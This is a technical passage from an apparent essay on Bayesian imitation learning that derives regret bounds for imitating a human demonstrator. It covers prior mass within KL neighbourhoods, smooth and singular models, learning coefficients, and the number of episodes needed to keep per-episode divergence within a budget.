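Introducing a radius loosens the bound only slightly if the radius is well chosen. For the uniform prior over the probability of A at n = 1,000, the regret is 2.95 nats, the radius-free bound is 3.45, and the two-term bound at its best radius is 4.18. In a smooth family with k parameters, where D(θ) is nearly quadratic around the demonstrator, the bound at the best radius is about ½ ln(πk) nats above the radius-free one. For a million parameters, that is 7.5 nats (own derivation).

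The radius-free bound is close to the regret in such families. Haussler and Opper prove a lower bound that, for large n, is about 0.69 nats per parameter below the radius-free bound. The lower bound fails only for a set of demonstrators with small prior mass, and it includes an extra constant that depends on how small we want that set to be. Their analysis assumes independent observations, but the actions of a human reacting to a changing situation aren't independent. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends Clarke and Barron's regret analysis to non-stationary, dependent sources with only mild technical assumptions.

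No ε or δ appears in the radius-free bound, which confirms that the radius belongs to the analysis and the learner never sets it.

Some other methods require the designer to pick a radius. Yang and Barron's predictor averages over a finite net of distributions, and the spacing of the net determines which distributions it includes. Zhang remarks that computing with such an explicit net is usually impossible or very difficult, and that a continuous prior achieves the same thing implicitly.

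We use neighbourhoods because the integral requires D(θ) for every candidate, and nobody knows D(θ) for a human demonstrator. The two-term bound requires only a region of candidates that we can show to be within δ and a lower limit on that region's prior mass.

### What each neighbourhood is good for

Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps could pass through any of 1,000 different forks, and the human reaches each with probability 0.001. Under the prior, a candidate is wrong at each fork with probability one half, independently across forks, and being wrong means 5 nats, as before. All candidates match the human everywhere else.

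Below a radius of 5, the worst-case set contains only the candidates that are right at all 1,000 forks. Their prior mass is 2^−1000, so the prior term (minus the log of that mass) is 693 nats. The sequence-level set with δ = 2.5 contains every candidate that is wrong at 500 forks or fewer, which is about half the prior, and its bound is 3.2 nats. The radius-free bound is 2.5 nats. The imitator's regret is 0.69 nats, because it reaches one fork per episode on average and gives each option there probability 1/2 (own calculation).

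A worst-case set needs only one calculation for all environments, including one that changes halfway through the demonstration, because its prior mass depends only on how the candidates and the demonstrator would behave after each history (own derivation). A sequence-level set needs a new calculation for each environment. If roadworks now send every episode through all 1,000 forks, each wrong turn adds 5 nats to a candidate's D(θ) instead of 0.005. The radius-free bound rises from 2.5 to 686 nats, which is also the actual regret of an imitator that starts from the prior. The worst-case bound stays at 693 nats.

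The same thing happens as demonstrations get longer. If the human drives the original route for 1,000 episodes and we treat them as one long sequence, a candidate's expected divergence at each wrong fork again adds up to 5 nats. The radius-free bound then reaches 686, and the sequence-level calculation has lost nearly all its advantage. The worst-case figure of 693 holds however long the human keeps driving.

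The worst-case bound caps the imitator's total regret while the human keeps demonstrating, but it does not guarantee good performance in rare situations. An imitator that has never seen a certain fork still gives each turn about the same probability, whichever neighbourhood the analyst used. If it trains on the old route and then drives alone through the roadworks, it will make many wrong turns, and the 693 nats limit how much it had left to learn.

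The average per-step set lies in between. For candidates whose expected divergence is the same at every step, the set doesn't depend on n, so an analyst can compute its prior mass once. Policies that adapt enter the set as n grows, as the table above showed. The set also depends on the environment, for the same reason as the sequence-level set.

Both conventions about length appear in the literature. Zhang uses a "critical prior-mass radius", which changes with n. It is the smallest ε that is at least as large as the negative log of the prior mass within ε of the true distribution, divided by n. *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (2022) replaces it with a radius that does not depend on the sample size and measures the distance between the prior and the true distribution. A fixed radius is convenient when the amount of data is not known in advance, but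 in a bound on total regret, any fixed positive radius adds a term proportional to n.

Neither the average nor the sequence-level set controls individual steps. A candidate with an average radius of 0.01 over 1,000 steps may have a divergence of 10 nats at one step and none elsewhere. This would happen if, at that step, the human were certain to brake and the candidate braked with probability 0.00005. Regret has the same limitation. Feder and colleagues give the example of a source whose second half is independent of its first, so a predictor that does extremely well up to the middle can do badly at the next step. They consider it reasonable to assume that real data are stationary enough for predictions to improve over time. A human who changes tasks halfway through a recording would violate that assumption.

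### Actions with probability zero

If a candidate gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, its D(θ) is infinite. It therefore lies outside every sequence-level and average set and contributes e^−∞ = 0 to the radius-free integral. This is not a problem as long as enough prior mass remains on other candidates.

An example from Haussler and Opper, retold here with a person pressing a button, shows that the bound still works when only half of the natural neighbourhood remains. The person responds after a fixed minimum delay plus an exponentially distributed random wait. A candidate with too long a minimum delay gives the person's fastest responses zero probability, so its divergence is infinite, however small the error. A candidate whose delay is too short by a fraction s of the mean wait has a divergence of only s. So only the half with shorter delays remains, and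 its prior mass is about ε times the prior density. With ε = 1/n, the two-term bound is ln n plus a constant (own derivation). Haussler and Opper find that the regret grows as ln n, twice as fast as in a smooth one-parameter family.

If all the candidates are deterministic and the human slips with probability 0.001 at each step, every candidate is infinitely far from the human, so every neighbourhood is empty and the bound is infinite at every radius. The regret may still be finite. For example, suppose the candidates are all the fixed sequences of A and B, with equal weights, and the human picks A with probability 0.8. Each candidate has infinite divergence from the human, but their average gives A and B probability 0.5 each at every step and has a regret of 0.193 nats per step (own calculation).

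The usual repair is smoothing. With M possible actions, replace each candidate's prediction with

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=(1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h)+\frac{\lambda}{M}$$

for some small λ. No action can now cost a candidate more than ln(M/λ) nats, and where the original divergence was finite it rises by at most −ln(1 − λ), or roughly λ per step. Take M = 100, λ = 0.001 and a human whose slips always lead to the same wrong action. A deterministic candidate that is right apart from the slips goes from an infinite divergence to 0.0046 nats per step (own calculation). That is 4.6 nats over 1,000 steps and 4,600 over a million, so the candidate is usable for short demonstrations and remains a poor match for long ones.

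With λ = 1/n, smoothing adds at most about one nat to the log-loss over the whole demonstration, and each surprising action adds at most ln(nM) nats. For a million steps and 100 actions, that limit is 18.4 nats per surprising action (own calculation).

Ryabko instead smooths a whole sequence at a time. He gives half the weight to a predictor that treats all actions as equally likely at every step. This caps the log loss at n ln M + ln 2 on any sequence and adds at most ln 2 to the original predictor's loss. The cap is enough for his purpose of keeping averages finite, but it is weak. If a single slip in 1,000 steps rules out every original candidate, only the equal-chances predictor is left, and the total loss is about 4,606 nats. With step-by-step smoothing at λ = 0.001, the total loss is 12.5 nats for a candidate that is otherwise right (own calculation).

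Smoothing the candidates also changes what the imitator does. With λ = 0.001, it picks an action at random about once in 1,000 steps. For a 1,000-step episode, a budget of 0.1 nats would require λ to be at most 0.0001, even if everything else were perfect (own calculation).

Haussler and Opper avoid this problem by smoothing only inside the proof. They compare the ordinary imitator with an imaginary one built from smoothed candidates, each mixed with a reference distribution whose weight is at most 1/n². Like any rival predictor, the imaginary imitator can beat the ordinary one by more than γ nats only for a set of demonstrators with prior mass at most e^−γ. For all other demonstrators, the ordinary imitator's regret is at most γ plus the bound given by the smoothed candidates' divergences, which are finite. The argument requires the demonstrator to be one of the original candidates, so it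 doesn't apply when all the candidates are deterministic and the human sometimes slips.

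## Set the radius for one long demonstration

The two-term bound holds at every radius, so for a demonstration of n steps we can pick whichever radius makes it smallest. Write c(ε) for the prior cost, which is minus the logarithm of the prior mass within an average of ε nats per step of the demonstrator. The best bound is then

$$B(n)=\min_{\varepsilon}\,\big[\,c(\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\,\big].$$

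Suppose that each candidate diverges from the demonstrator at a steady average rate, so that n enters only through the second term.

### Where narrowing the radius stops paying

If we narrow the radius by a small amount h, the prior cost rises by about −c′(ε)h and the linear term falls by nh. At the best radius these changes cancel:

$$-c'(\varepsilon)=n .$$

With a longer demonstration, the same reduction in radius lowers the radius term of the bound by more, so the best radius never increases as n grows. The prior term is usually infinite at a radius of zero and vanishes at very large radii, so the best radius lies in between. If an exact copy of the demonstrator has positive prior weight, the best radius can be zero.

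The best radius ε equals the slope of B(n), because one extra step at an unchanged radius adds ε nats. Readjusting the radius afterwards barely changes the bound, since the two terms already balance (own derivation). The bound on total regret therefore grows more slowly than n exactly when the best radius shrinks to zero as n grows, which requires candidates arbitrarily close to the demonstrator.

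Often we know the prior term c(ε) only roughly. Finding the radius ε_b where the two terms are equal, c(ε_b) = nε_b, is then enough. The total there is 2nε_b, at most twice the minimum, because every wider radius has a linear term of at least nε_b and every narrower one has a prior term of at least nε_b (own derivation). This ε_b is Zhang's critical prior-mass radius.

Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart use nearly the same balance in their theory of posterior contraction, which describes how fast the posterior concentrates around the true source. They require the prior to put at least e^(−Cnε) of its mass within KL divergence ε of the source, for some constant C. They also limit how much the log ratios vary and how large the model is. Bounding cumulative regret requires only the condition on prior mass.

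### Smooth models with k parameters

Suppose the model has k parameters, each of which affects behaviour, and the demonstrator corresponds to the setting θ*. Close to θ*, the divergence per step is nearly quadratic:

$$\tfrac1n D(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}J\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where J is the Fisher information per step. The candidates within ε fill an ellipsoid. Each of its k axes is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), and

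$$c(\varepsilon)=\frac k2\ln\frac1\varepsilon+b$$

for some constant b. The slope of the prior cost is −k/(2ε). Setting it equal to −n gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{k}{2n},\qquad B(n)=\frac k2\ln\frac{2n}{k}+\frac k2+b .$$

The linear term nε equals k/2 at every length, so the bound grows only through the prior term, which rises with the logarithm of n. The table shows the result for k = 100, omitting the constant b (own calculation).

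| Steps | Radius | Prior cost (nats) | Linear term (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 (best) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 (best) | 495 | 50 | 545 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 (unchanged) | 150 | 50,000 | 50,150 |

Halving the radius reduces the neighbourhood's prior mass, which adds 35 nats to the bound at any episode length. Halving it from 0.05 lowers the rest of the bound by only 25 nats at 1,000 steps, but by 25,000 nats at a million steps.

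Using a radius r times the best one adds (k/2)(r − 1 − ln r) nats to the bound. For k = 100, a radius ten times too wide adds 335 nats and one ten times too narrow adds 70 (own calculation), so if we are unsure of k, guessing low is safer. Setting ε = 1/n, which ignores k, still gives a total that grows as (k/2) ln n.

The constant b can be large. Working out the ellipsoid's volume gives

$$b=\ln\Gamma\!\Big(\frac k2+1\Big)-\frac k2\ln 2\pi+\frac12\ln\det J-\ln w(\theta^*),$$

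where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and w(θ*) is the prior density at the demonstrator. Suppose a human meets one of 100 equally likely situations at each step and picks action A with probability 0.8 in every one. The imitator doesn't know that the probabilities are equal and starts with a separate uniform prior for each. Then b is −82, and the bound at a million steps is 463 nats instead of 545. Clarke and Barron's formula puts the actual regret at 410, so the two-term bound gives away 53 nats, or about half a nat per parameter (own calculation).

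Could a better prior slow the growth? Takeuchi and Barron quote the lowest worst-case expected regret that any predictor can achieve in a smooth family:

$$\frac k2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\ln\int\sqrt{\det J(\theta)}\,d\theta+o(1).$$

In the example this is about 433 nats (own calculation). The uniform prior does better than that for this human and worse for some others, but no choice of prior removes the (k/2) ln n term.

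Clarke and Barron assumed independent observations. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) argue that the logarithmic law also holds for sequences with memory, under two conditions. The divergence between two candidates over a whole sequence must grow in proportion to its length, and the uncertainty that remains in the sequence once we know the parameters must also grow in proportion to length, up to a constant. A driver with steady habits might satisfy both conditions, but one who keeps learning new routes probably wouldn't.

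### Networks in which most parameters barely matter

If every parameter counted, the formula k/(2n) would give a network with a billion parameters a radius of 500 nats per step at a million steps. A radius that large would be useless, because guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens loses at most 10.8 nats per step (own calculation). Theorem 1 of Feder and colleagues instead uses only the number of parameters that noticeably affect behaviour.

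Their prior is uniform over a region of d-dimensional parameter space that fits inside a ball of radius R. They use the Fisher information for the whole sequence, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply behaviour changes in each direction. Call these f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ f_d. The candidates within a total divergence of nε again form an ellipsoid, which extends √(2nε/f_i) from its centre in direction i. In a direction with a tiny eigenvalue, this distance is greater than R, so the proof cuts it to R. Such a direction doesn't reduce the prior mass at all. If k directions remain uncut,

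$$w(A_\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{\frac{2n\varepsilon}{R^2 f_i}},$$

and k is the effective number of parameters. Substituting this into the two-term bound gives, in nats,

$$R_n\;\le\;n\varepsilon-\frac k2\ln(2n\varepsilon)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(R^2f_i).$$

The derivative is zero at nε = k/2, the same linear term as before. Then

$$R_n\;\le\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[1+\ln\frac{R^2f_i}{k}\Big]\qquad\text{if}\quad f_{k+1}\le\frac{k}{R^2}.$$

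The published theorem has a different constant. It uses base-2 logarithms and gives the best radius as k/(2n log₂e), but differentiating the preceding line of the proof gives k log₂e/(2n). In nats, the printed radius is 0.24k/n and the correct one is 0.5k/n. The bound holds at any radius, so the error only loosens the result, by 0.107 nats per effective parameter, or 10.7 nats for k = 100 (own calculation). The quadratic approximation in the proof also holds as written only with natural logarithms.

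The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The demonstrator must be one of the candidates, and the proof centres the ball on it. The proof also ignores the error in the quadratic approximation, even in the flat directions, where the neighbourhood extends to the edge of the ball. An approximation that is good close to the demonstrator could fail well before that edge. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to the form of the regret than as a guarantee for a particular network.

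The total number of parameters doesn't drop out either. If each parameter ranges from −a to a, a ball that encloses the whole region has R² = a²d. The eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to n, so the leading terms are

$$\frac k2\,(\ln n+\ln d).$$

Suppose 100 of a billion parameters matter, and a² times the per-step eigenvalue is 1 for each of them. The bound at a million steps is then 1,547 nats, about 1,000 more than the figure without the constant. The condition on f_{k+1} requires that product to be below 10^−13 for every other direction (own calculation). The limit is this strict because the other directions, nearly a billion of them, may together add only k/2 = 50 nats.

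Feder and colleagues interpret the two logarithms as the length of a code. With n steps of data, each parameter is worth specifying to about √n distinct levels, which takes ½ ln n nats. The (k/2) ln d term is, up to a factor of two, the number of nats needed to specify which k of the d parameters are in use.

The ellipsoid may also miss most of the prior mass. Reordering the units in a layer of a network leaves its behaviour unchanged, and Feder and colleagues note that such symmetries can create separate regions of equally good parameters. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings. If their regions don't overlap, counting all of them lowers the prior term in the bound by 5,912 nats (own calculation). If the regions merge, as they may in a network with very flat directions, the ellipsoid already accounts for part of this reduction.

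### Singular models and the learning coefficient

If a network's behaviour depends on the product of two weights, setting either one to zero removes the effect of the other. The parameters that match the demonstrator then form crossing lines or surfaces, and no ellipsoid describes their neighbourhood. Statisticians call such models singular. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe how the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks in these models, using the singular learning theory of Sumio Watanabe. If the prior density is smooth and positive, the prior mass follows the same law:

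$$w(A_\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a smooth model λ is k/2 and m is 1. In general the prior cost is

$$c(\varepsilon)=\lambda\ln\frac1\varepsilon-(m-1)\ln\ln\frac1\varepsilon+b .$$

For large n, the best radius is about λ/n, the linear term is about λ, and the bound is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant. So λ replaces k/2 throughout.

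Lau and colleagues illustrate the exponent λ with two-parameter loss functions. For w₁² + w₂², which is small only in a disc around the origin, λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is small all along both axes, λ is 1/4. Narrowing the radius a hundredfold lowers the log prior mass by 4.6 nats for the first loss and by only 1.2 nats for the second (own calculation).

For an example with a demonstrator, suppose the human picks A half the time. Each candidate sets the log-odds of A to w₁w₂, and the prior on both weights is uniform between −1 and 1. A candidate matches the human whenever either weight is zero, and the prior mass within ε is close to

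$$s\Big(1+\ln\frac1s\Big),\qquad s=\sqrt{8\varepsilon},$$

so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. At a million steps the best bound is 4.7 nats. If w₁ instead set the log-odds in half of the situations and w₂ set them in the other half, both weights would have to be close to zero, and the bound would be 12.3 nats (own calculation).

For the same pair of weights, the bound rises to about 7 nats if the human's log-odds are 0.5, because only the curves where w₁w₂ = 0.5 match (own calculation). In a singular model, λ and m depend on the demonstrator as well as on the network. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives a statistical example, a mixture of two bell curves fitted to data that came from just one. This model has three parameters and a λ of 3/4, while a smooth model with three parameters would have a λ of 3/2.

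*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same growth by constructing a code. The sender first transmits a candidate within a set tolerance of the source, then encodes the data with it. With a tolerance proportional to 1/n, the excess length is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a bounded term. A finer tolerance would be wasted, because even the best-fitting candidate typically diverges from the source by about 1/n per step.

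Watanabe's theorem about the Bayesian predictor itself requires more conditions, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists. The observations must be independent, and the parameters must lie in a bounded region. The log ratio between the source and a candidate must be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning it equals its own power series near every point. A further condition limits how widely this ratio varies.

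Our bound on expected regret needs fewer assumptions, because the volume law alone determines its prior term (own derivation). But the law assumes that the divergence is analytic. Networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink where it changes from zero to a straight line, don't obviously satisfy this.

Troiani and Murfet also extend the bound to a much broader predictor, the Solomonoff distribution, which averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. One of these programs draws a network's parameters from the prior and then generates data. It specifies the parameters more precisely as it runs, so rounding changes the log probability of step t by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the sequence is. The Solomonoff predictor's upper bound therefore has the same λ ln n term, plus a constant for the length of the program.

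Nobody knows the true value of λ for large transformers, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. The law also describes only the limit of vanishingly small radii, and a million steps may not be enough data to reach it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate neighbourhood volumes directly, without relying on the limit.

### Rich classes, where the demonstrator always has more detail

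So far a fixed number, k/2 or λ, has set the rate of growth. A human's habits may contain finer and finer detail that each new stretch of data makes worth learning. A simple model of this is a prior cost that grows as a power of the inverse radius, c(ε) = Cε^(−α). Minimising Cε^(−α) + nε gives

$$\varepsilon=\Big(\frac{\alpha C}{n}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}},\qquad B(n)=(1+\alpha)\,\alpha^{-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}\,C^{\frac1{1+\alpha}}\,n^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}} .$$

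The prior cost is now 1/α times the linear term, so both grow together. The table takes C = 1 (own calculation).

| α | Growth of the total | Bound at 1,000 steps (nats) | Bound at 1,000,000 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n^(1/3) | 19 | 189 |
| 1 | n^(1/2) | 63 | 2,000 |
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 189 | 18,899 |

The average regret per step still goes to zero in every row, but it does so more slowly as α increases and the exponent approaches 1.

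Bialek and colleagues study priors in which the density of candidates at divergence D from the source is proportional to exp(−B/D^μ). They find that the prior average of e^(−nD), the quantity inside the radius-free bound, decays exponentially in n^(μ/(μ+1)). Their leading constant matches the one above when C = B and α = μ (own calculation). With a well-chosen radius, the bound therefore exceeds the radius-free bound only by terms that grow logarithmically in n.

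Power laws can arise even in a network with finitely many parameters. Suppose the eigenvalues in Feder and colleagues' theorem fall off as i^(−β) instead of dropping suddenly. As the demonstration gets longer, more of them exceed the threshold k/R², and k grows as n^(1/(1+β)). The bound is then about (1 + β)k/2, which is the power law with α = 1/β. With β = 1 and R² times the largest per-step eigenvalue equal to 1, k rises from 32 at 1,000 steps to 1,000 at a million, and the bound in nats is about k. Logarithmic growth would return once k reached the full number of parameters (own derivation).

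The exponent α can also depend on how many things the human pays attention to. Suppose the probability of braking varies smoothly with p measurements, such as speed and distance, and has s derivatives. To keep the divergence below ε, we must know this probability to within about √ε. If we divide the range of measurements into cells of width h and fit a simple polynomial in each, the error is about h^s. We therefore need cells of width about ε^(1/(2s)), and there are about ε^(−p/(2s)) of them. For a prior suited to such functions, α is p/(2s), ignoring logarithms. With one derivative, the regret grows as n^(1/3) for one measurement and as n^(5/6) for ten. At a million steps, these are 100 and 100,000, ignoring constants (own derivation).

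A similar trade-off appears if we average over demonstrators instead of fixing one. Draw the demonstrator θ from the prior, and let θ̃ be a rough description of it, itself one of the candidates. The mutual information I(θ; θ̃) is the average number of nats that the description reveals about the demonstrator. Let r(ε) be the smallest mutual information for which the expected divergence per step from θ to θ̃ is at most ε. Engineers call r the rate-distortion function. Then

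$$\text{average of }R_n\text{ over the prior}\;\le\;\min_\varepsilon\,[\,r(\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\,].$$

The proof applies the radius-free argument to a predictor whose prior is the overall distribution of θ̃, with v as the distribution of θ̃ given θ. That predictor's average regret is at most r(ε) + nε. The imitator with the original prior does at least as well, since no predictor has a lower average regret over demonstrators drawn from that prior (own derivation). Jeon and Van Roy build a theory of machine learning around a bound of this form. The bound has the advantage of needing no separate prior term for each demonstrator, but a particular human could be much harder to imitate than the average. Demonstrators for whom the imitator's regret is at least ten times the average can make up at most a tenth of the prior.

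### A rough copy against an exact one

The smooth formulas may not hold until the demonstration is very long. Bialek and colleagues warn that a prior may have so much of its mass at some nonzero divergence from the source that the closest candidates don't matter at realistic lengths.

Suppose one candidate is a simple approximation of the human with a prior cost of 10,000 nats and a divergence of 0.01 nats per step. Another is an exact copy with a prior cost of 1,000,000 nats. The bound is the smaller of two totals:

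$$R_n\;\le\;\min\big(10{,}000+0.01\,n,\;\;1{,}000{,}000\big).$$

The two bounds are equal when 0.01n = 990,000, at n = 99,000,000. Before that, the rough copy gives the better bound. At a million steps its total is 20,000 nats, half of it from the divergence. After n = 99,000,000, the exact copy gives the better bound, which doesn't grow with n because the exact copy adds no divergence.

The imitator's posterior also shifts from the rough copy to the exact one at about the same point. The rough copy starts with e^990,000 times the weight of the exact one, and its log-odds fall by an average of 0.01 nats per step, so the shift takes about 99 million steps. If the rough copy's divergence comes from many small errors, the variance of the log ratio is about twice its mean, and the standard deviation of the shift's timing is only about 140,000 steps (own calculation).

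For most of that time the imitator behaves like the rough copy and accumulates about 10 nats of regret every thousand steps. Its average regret per step levels off near 0.01 long before the changeover, so someone watching the learning curve might reasonably conclude it had stopped improving.

Adding a third candidate of intermediate quality, with a negative log prior weight of 100,000 nats and a divergence of 0.001, greatly reduces the total. Its total falls below the rough copy's after 10 million steps, and at 99 million steps it is 199,000 nats instead of 1,000,000. The exact copy now has the lowest total only after 900 million steps. The rough and intermediate copies both lie on the curve c(ε) = 100/ε, and a prior with candidates all along that curve would have a bound of 20√n, which is also 199,000 nats at 99 million steps (own calculation). So the regret depends more on whether the prior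 includes a good range of approximations than on how much weight it gives the exact human.

### When a further episode fits the budget

Regret is sublinear in smooth models, singular models and rich classes, and it is bounded if an exact copy has positive weight. With only the rough copy, the bound keeps growing by 0.01 nats per step. None of the examples with large prior terms comes close to meeting a limit of 0.1 nats for the demonstration itself. Even the 100-parameter model has a linear term of 50 nats at its best radius.

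The regret over a further H steps after a long demonstration can become small. The slope of B(n) is the best radius ε, so those steps add about Hε to the bound when H is short compared with n. This only estimates the added regret, because the difference between two upper bounds isn't itself an upper bound. In the smooth case, the estimate agrees with the k/(2n) per step that Feder and colleagues derive for independent observations. Keeping the estimate to at most K nats requires the best radius to fall to K/H, the same limit as for a single episode. The table gives the demonstration length at which this happens for K = 0.1 (own calculation).

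| Prior | Total regret | Steps needed for H = 1,000 | Steps needed for H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, k = 100 | grows as 50 ln n | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Singular, λ = 10 | grows as 10 ln n | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Rich, α = 1 and C = 1 | grows as √n | 100 million | 100 trillion |
| Rough copy only | grows as 0.01n | never | never |
| Rough copy and exact copy | at most 1,000,000 nats | just over 99 million | just over 99 million |

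An episode a thousand times longer needs a demonstration a thousand times longer in the smooth and singular rows, and a million times longer in the rich class, because the best radius there shrinks only as 1/√n. At one action per second, 100 trillion steps would take about three million years.

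## Use many episodes, or one that never restarts

For the smooth model with k = 100 and a budget of 0.1 nats, both demonstration lengths above amount to 500 episodes. Episode length therefore matters much less when the human can restart many times, as a commuter does on a daily drive.

### Treating an episode as one observation

Suppose the human demonstrates N independent episodes of H steps, and neither the human nor the candidates carry anything over from one episode to the next. A candidate's divergence over all NH steps is then N times its divergence over one episode, D_ep(θ). If δ is the sequence radius for a single episode, the two-term bound becomes

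$$R_{NH}\;\le\;-\ln w\{\theta: D_{\text{ep}}(\theta)\le\delta\}+N\delta .$$

This is the original bound with episodes in place of steps. H affects only which policies lie within δ.

In a smooth model with k effective parameters, the best δ is k/(2N), so the best per-step radius is ε = k/(2NH). Dividing the bound by N gives the average regret per episode:

$$\frac{R_{NH}}{N}\;\le\;\frac{k}{2N}\Big[\ln\frac{2NH}{k}+1\Big]+\frac bN .$$

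The approximation adds k/(2N) nats per episode, however long the episodes are. The logarithm still depends on H because longer episodes reveal smaller differences between policies, which leaves fewer candidates within δ. If steps after the hundredth revealed nothing new about the human, lengthening episodes beyond 100 steps would not raise the bound (own derivation).

For k = 100 and a budget of 0.1 nats, and omitting the constant b, the required number of episodes N satisfies N = 500[1 + ln(NH/50)] (own calculation).

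| Steps per episode | Episodes needed | Best radius (nats per step) | Approximation cost per episode (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,400 | 0.0000078 | 0.0078 |
| 10,000 | 7,600 | 0.00000066 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 0.000000005 | 0.0050 |

Going from 10,000 steps per episode to 1,000,000 raises the number of episodes by only a third. The constant b matters about as much. With b = −82, as in the earlier example of 100 situations, the number of episodes in the middle row falls to about 6,700. Total demonstration time still grows greatly with episode length. At one action per second, the middle row takes 2.4 years of demonstration and the last row about 320 years.

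These figures are much larger than 500 because they average over all N episodes, including the early ones, when the imitator had seen few demonstrations. The 500 is only an estimate of when the next episode alone will fit the budget. To get a guarantee, a developer can pick a whole number at random from 0 to N − 1 and stop the demonstrations after that many episodes. The imitator's expected regret in a fresh episode then equals the average over N episodes, if that episode comes from the same source as the demonstrations (own derivation).

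### Policy covers for a single trained network

Developers usually train one network to fit the record instead of averaging over every candidate. Foster and colleagues analyse this practice, assuming that training selects the policy with the lowest total log loss on N independent episodes. They measure the result by the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's distribution over episodes, P, and the fitted policy's, P̂:

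$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,\hat P)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{\hat P(x)}\Big)^2 .$$

The squared distance h is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no episode in common. The fitted policy causes an event that the demonstrator never causes with probability at most h − h²/4 (own derivation). If h is at most 0.1, this probability is at most 9.75 percent, close to the 9.5 percent limit for a KL divergence of 0.1 nats.

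The proof is simplest for a finite list of policies that includes the demonstrator. Take a rival at squared distance h. On one demonstrated episode, the square root of the rival's likelihood divided by the demonstrator's has an expected value of 1 − h/2. Over N independent episodes the expectation is (1 − h/2)^N, which is at most e^(−Nh/2). By Markov's inequality, this also limits the chance that the rival fits the whole record at least as well as the demonstrator. Adding up these chances over a list Π of |Π| policies shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the fitted policy satisfies

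$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,\hat P)\;\le\;\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\eta}.$$

A network with real-valued parameters offers infinitely many policies, so a finite list has to stand in for them. A policy cover at precision ε is a list 𝒞_ε such that every policy π in the class has a counterpart π′ on the list with

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi'(a\mid h)}\le\varepsilon$$

for every action a after every history h. The log ratio for an episode is the sum of H such terms, because the environment's probabilities cancel. To keep the total within δ, the precision per step has to be δ/H. With this substitution, Theorem C.1 of Foster and colleagues gives, in the notation used here,

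$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,\hat P)\;\le\;\min_{\delta>0}\Big\{\frac6N\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal C_{\delta/H}|}{\eta}+4\delta\Big\}+2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

when the demonstrator is in the class; misspecification adds another term. The logarithm of the cover's size corresponds to the prior cost of one member when all members have equal weight, and 4δ corresponds to the linear term.

The last term covers imperfect training. If the network's log loss exceeds the best possible by ε_opt nats per episode, the bound rises by twice that amount. To keep this increase below 0.1 with a million steps per episode, the network's average loss must be within 0.00000005 nats per step of the best possible (own calculation). Developers usually report average loss far less precisely than that.

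H appears explicitly in the theorem only through the precision δ/H. Foster and colleagues remark that the dependence on H is therefore at most logarithmic for parametric classes, where the log of the cover's size grows as ln(1/ε), and can be polynomial for nonparametric ones. For a cover of size ε^−k, the best δ is 3k/(2N). With k = 100 and a target of 0.1, the bound requires about 100,000 episodes at H = 10,000 and 129,000 at H = 1,000,000 (own calculation). These figures are roughly 13 times the Bayesian ones and grow just as slowly with H. Part of the gap comes from the theorem's constants. Much of the rest arises because a log ratio is proportional to a parameter's error, while KL divergence is proportional to its square, so a cover measured by log ratio must be finer.

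If the log of the cover's size instead grows as ε^−α, the number of episodes needed grows as H^α (own derivation). With α = 1, we need a thousand times as many episodes if each is a thousand times longer. The Bayesian bound has the same exponent when its prior term grows as ε^−α. Foster and colleagues leave open the best possible dependence on H for such classes.

### Does KL divergence force a factor of H?

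A 2024 analysis by Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues bounds the KL divergence of a fitted policy. The bound grows linearly with H and requires every action to have a minimum probability. Foster and colleagues expect both limitations to be inherent to KL divergence.

An example shows why this is plausible for a single fitted policy (own calculation). Suppose the environment sends one episode in 1,000 down a side road, where the human turns left at each of 1,000 steps. A second policy matches the human elsewhere but gives a left turn a probability of 0.01 at each step on the side road. There is a 90 percent chance that 100 recorded episodes include no side road, in which case both policies fit the data equally well. If training selects the second policy, its KL divergence from the human is 4.6 nats per episode, and it would be 4,600 if the side road had a million steps. Its squared Hellinger distance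 is about 0.002 at either length.

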